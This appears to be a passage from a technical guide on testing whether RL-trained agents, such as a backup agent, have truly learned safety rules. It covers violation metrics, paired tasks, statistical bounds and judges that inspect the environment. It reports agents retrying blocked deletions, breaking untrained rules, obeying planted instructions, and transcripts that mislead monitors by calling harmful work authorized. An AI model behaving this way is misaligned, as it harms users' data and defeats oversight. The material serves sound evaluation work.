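The trainer should report five numbers separately, because an agent can look good on any one of them for a bad reason. Safe completion means the agent finished the task without committing a violation, counting refused attempts as violations. The table gives illustrative results over 100 episodes. Only the third agent runs with a blocker, which stops 98% of deletions.

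| Agent | Task success | Safe completion | Episodes with an attempt | Episodes with executed harm | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always deletes without checking | 95 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tries to delete, then archives if refused | 61 | 0 | 100 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Archives first | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usually archives, but sometimes breaks rules repeatedly | 62 | 57 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |

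An agent can have a perfect violation record because it never acts. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* raises a similar possibility about its own results. Its agents trained with a learned approval signal showed no reward hacking, but they trained for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original work, and may not have learned enough to be able to cheat.

Task success can be just as misleading. *OSGuard* includes 45 computer-use tasks with ordinary instructions in environments that make an unsafe shortcut tempting. The agent reached the requested goal in all 45, but only 28 runs were safe. Adding a model that screened each action cut the unsafe completions from 17 to 15 and left the safe ones at 28. The screening model made one unsafe run safe and stopped two others, one unsafe and one that had been safe.

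### Paired tasks

Shen's paired permissions are a good model for these tests. For the backup agent, the archive could hold verified copies of a folder in one version of the task and no copies in the other. An agent that deletes the folder immediately in both versions is ignoring the rule, and one that never deletes it in either has learned to avoid deletion. The trainer should score each pair as a unit, because an agent that decides at random gets half of the single tasks right but only a quarter of the pairs.

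The pairs should also include rules that the agent hasn't practiced. Shen trained agents under a limit on total service requests, then gave each account its own allowance, which the agent could not transfer to another account. In 96 attempts under tight allowances, the untrained model committed 15 profitable violations, the agent trained on task reward 75, and the penalized agent 3. Including unprofitable violations, the totals were 33, 78 and 15. The penalized agent therefore still broke the new rule in about 16% of attempts, and counting only profitable violations greatly understates this. It had not become too cautious to use larger allowances, since it used the extra permission lawfully in 94 of 96 attempts, against 60 for the untrained model.

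### Turning the blocker off

A blocker can hide an agent's continued attempts at blocked actions, as it did in Yu and colleagues' simulated bank, and the agent can come to depend on it, as the Snake players did. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots with a filter that corrects unsafe actions. The robots learn to cooperate with the filter, and the paper calls it critical to use the same filter after training.

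When a safeguard is text in the model's input, a high training reward can wrongly suggest that training worked. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a model trained by GRPO with a safety guardrail in its context earned a higher average training reward than models trained by two other methods, but it showed no improvement on new prompts without the guardrail.

The test without a blocker must still run in a sandbox. The sandbox should hold invented customer data and have no connection to outside systems, so that an upload reaches only a dummy server.

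### Harms and lengths missing from training

The tests should move the sandbox's clock forward to reveal late harms, and include permitted calls that together cause a disclosure. They can also recreate real failures, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. A good result on one kind of harm may not carry over to another. Shen also tested an agent that had trained with the penalty on software repair alone, where it broke no rules. On the resource-allocation task, which it had never seen, it broke rules in 27 of 48 attempts, compared with 29 for the untrained model and 36 for the agent trained on task reward. On another set of allocation tasks, also new to the agent, the penalized agent and the untrained model each had 39 violations in 62 attempts, and the agent trained on task reward had 46. The penalty seems to have kept training from making the agent less safe, but it didn't make the agent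 reliably safer than the untrained model.

Longer episodes give the agent more chances to break a rule. If it commits a violation on 0.1% of calls, independently of what came before, about 2% of 20-call episodes and 18% of 200-call episodes will contain at least one. A much higher measured rate on long episodes suggests that the agent's behavior gets worse as the episode grows, perhaps because it loses track of its instructions.

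### What a clean record proves

If the agent breaks a rule with probability $p$ in each run, the chance of $n$ independent clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 48 clean runs this gives about 6%. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the same formula to test control policies. The table instead shows how many runs would establish a given bound.

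| Bound on the violation rate | Runs needed if all are clean | Runs needed if one has a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

These numbers apply only if the trainer decides beforehand how many runs to do and how many violations to accept. Adding runs until the record looks good enough makes the bound too optimistic. If a company runs the backup agent on 1,000 machines every night, a 0.1% violation rate still means about one violation a night.

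Repeated attempts at the same task provide less evidence than attempts at different tasks. Shen's 48 attempts were two at each of 24 tasks. If both attempts at a task always had the same outcome, there would be only 24 independent results, and the bound would be 11.7%. The correct bound is probably between 6% and 11.7%. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reports a similar range for its own result of zero, from 4.95% if the individual results are independent to 11.29% if only the 25 tasks are.

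Published results of zero often leave out the information needed for this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results from AI developers. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, and some reports gave no denominator.

Rare violations are hard to measure because there are too few distinct tasks, not too few sandboxes. Shen's training and evaluation sets together contain at least 807 tasks. Even if every task were new to the agent and produced no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate would be about 0.4%. That bound also covers only violations the detector can catch. If it catches half of them, 299 runs with no detected violations bound the true rate at 2%, not 1%.

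Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also arrives at 299 runs for a 1% rate, and shows how weak a smaller test is for rarer harms. A clean result on 520 prompts barely distinguishes a model with a 0.1% harm rate from one with half that rate, because it is about 77% as likely from the first as from the second. If a test instead draws out harm from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time, a single clean run gives about as much evidence as 4,400 clean ordinary prompts. For the backup agent, the equivalent test is on a machine with a slow archive, where the agent has the strongest incentive to delete records. A clean result there is much stronger evidence that the agent has learned the rule, although the violation rate there isn't the rate in ordinary use.

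Composed harms are harder to rule out when progress carries over between episodes. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four stages. An agent tries each stage ten times from a prepared starting point and always fails. Assuming the agent does no better in real use and each failure sends it back to the start, we can be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the whole task within 169 further attempts is below 1%. If the agent keeps its progress, the same bound holds for only 10 attempts. A folder that the backup agent made public on Monday may still be public when it writes a customer summary on Tuesday, so some tests should carry the sandbox's state from one episode to the next.

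### Why one training run isn't enough

Two training runs that differ only in their seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices, such as the order of the training tasks, can produce noticeably different agents. Testing one agent thousands of times measures that agent precisely but doesn't show what another run of the same method would produce. Showing that a step-level penalty works better than a trajectory-level one therefore requires several training runs of each, whereas a company deciding whether to deploy a particular agent needs tests of that agent.

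The spread varies a lot between experiments:

- *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) trained language models with three seeds each. Most standard deviations were between one and three points, but the largest was 6.9.
- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variance between training runs was about twice the sampling variance that papers usually report as their error bar.
- *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two reward objectives. Under one of them, the measured effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 across three seeds, and the spread between runs exceeded the difference between the objectives.
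- In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained models to write code, scores for a 32-billion-parameter model varied by about half a point or less. For a 7-billion-parameter model they varied by 0.7 to 1 point, and the ranking of the training conditions didn't change.

None of these experiments measured safety violations, but Li and Shi's Terminal-Bench experiment did. The standard deviation across its five penalized runs was almost as large as their average violation rate, so a single run could have landed near zero or at about twice the average. The earlier formula also applies to training runs. If three out of three runs produce a safe agent, the method could still produce an unsafe one up to 63% of the time. If five out of five do, the figure is still up to 45%. A few runs can therefore show a large average difference between two penalties, but not that bad runs are rare.

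### A judge that inspects the environment

Fixed checks on the final state miss harms that their designers didn't anticipate. A check that looks for a stolen file in one folder finds nothing if the agent copied it to another. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, tested a language model that inspects the environment after an episode with read-only tools. The model is given a general definition of harm and decides what to look for.

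Setia and colleagues compared this judge with fixed checks, a judge that reads only the transcript, and a single judge with access to both sources. The file and browser tasks came from one safety benchmark and the desktop tasks from another, which has human labels. They had no fixed checks for the desktop tasks.

| Harms caught | File tasks | Browser tasks | Desktop tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed checks | 8 of 44 | 15 of 22 | not tested |
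| Transcript judge | 30 of 44 | 5 of 22 | 41 of 61 |
| Environment judge | 39 of 44 | 21 of 22 | 39 of 61 |
| Either of the two judges | 41 of 44 | 21 of 22 | 47 of 61 |
| One judge with both sources | 40 of 43 | 20 of 22 | 42 of 61 |

The 8 of 44 result understates how well fixed checks would work in ordinary use, because Setia and colleagues deliberately changed how the agent caused most of the harms. Of 32 such harms, the fixed checks caught none and the environment judge caught 28. On file tasks that followed the expected route, the fixed checks were right 7 times out of 8.

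The environment judge can miss harms that leave no trace, such as when an agent obeys a planted instruction without changing anything. It also missed a deletion because it couldn't distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed. For the backup agent's records, comparing against a copy of the original disk is still the better check. The judge would be more useful for finding customer data in places nobody thought to search.

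Two separate judges, one reading the transcript and one inspecting the environment, caught slightly more than a single judge given both sources. On the desktop tasks, the judge with both sources made 12.6 tool calls per episode, compared with 24.1 for the environment judge. The transcript can also mislead. In one test, the agent ran the same harmful command with the same result, but the instructions described the work as fully authorized. The transcript judge's catches fell from 4 of 6 to 1 of 6, while the environment judge caught all 6 both times. Six episodes are too few to be confident about the size of that drop.

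Combining the two judges raised false alarms from 6 to 15 of 86 harmless desktop episodes, or about 17%. At that rate, 299 harmless test runs would produce about 52 flags, few enough for people to review but far too many to feed into the training reward. The environment judge returned no verdict on 26 of 75 browser episodes. Setia and colleagues, who work at an AI-assurance firm, ran each file and browser task only once. They suggest using the judge occasionally to find routes that the fixed checks miss, then writing new fixed checks for them. The same approach would suit the backup agent's test tasks.

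### Symptoms and likely causes

The diagnoses below are inferences from how each penalty works, not experimental findings, so the table includes a way to check each one before changing the training.

| Symptom | Likely cause | How to check | Change to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many attempts but few effects | The blocker prevents the harm, and refused calls carry no penalty | Run the agent with the blocker off | Penalize attempts, and let deletions run in the training sandbox |
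| Violations that cluster after the first | A single deduction per episode makes later violations free | Start the agent midway through the same task, once with a violation in its history and once without | Deduct for each harm, up to a cap |
| Fewer but larger violations | The penalty counts calls, so one script with many harms costs the same as one with a single harm | Compare records lost per episode with violations per episode | Count the effects of each call: files, permissions and transfers |
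| Safe steps with bad endings | The rules examine one call at a time, so they miss late and composed harms | Trace a sample of bad endings through the log | Add a final-state check, running totals and labels that follow the data |
| Falling use of permitted tools | The detector wrongly flags the tool, or λ is so large that acting doesn't pay | Review the flags on that tool, and compare task success on the permitted half of each pair | Correct the rule first, then lower λ or add a credit for the compliant action |

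Some of these symptoms have harmless explanations. Violations cluster if a few tasks are much harder than the rest, so the check in the second row uses the same task for both starts. An agent may also use a tool less because it has stopped making unnecessary calls, in which case its success on permitted tasks shouldn't fall.

The trainer should make one change at a time and test each change on new tasks. If the trainer bases several rounds of changes on the same tasks, the penalty will gradually fit those tasks, and a clean record on them will no longer support the bounds above.
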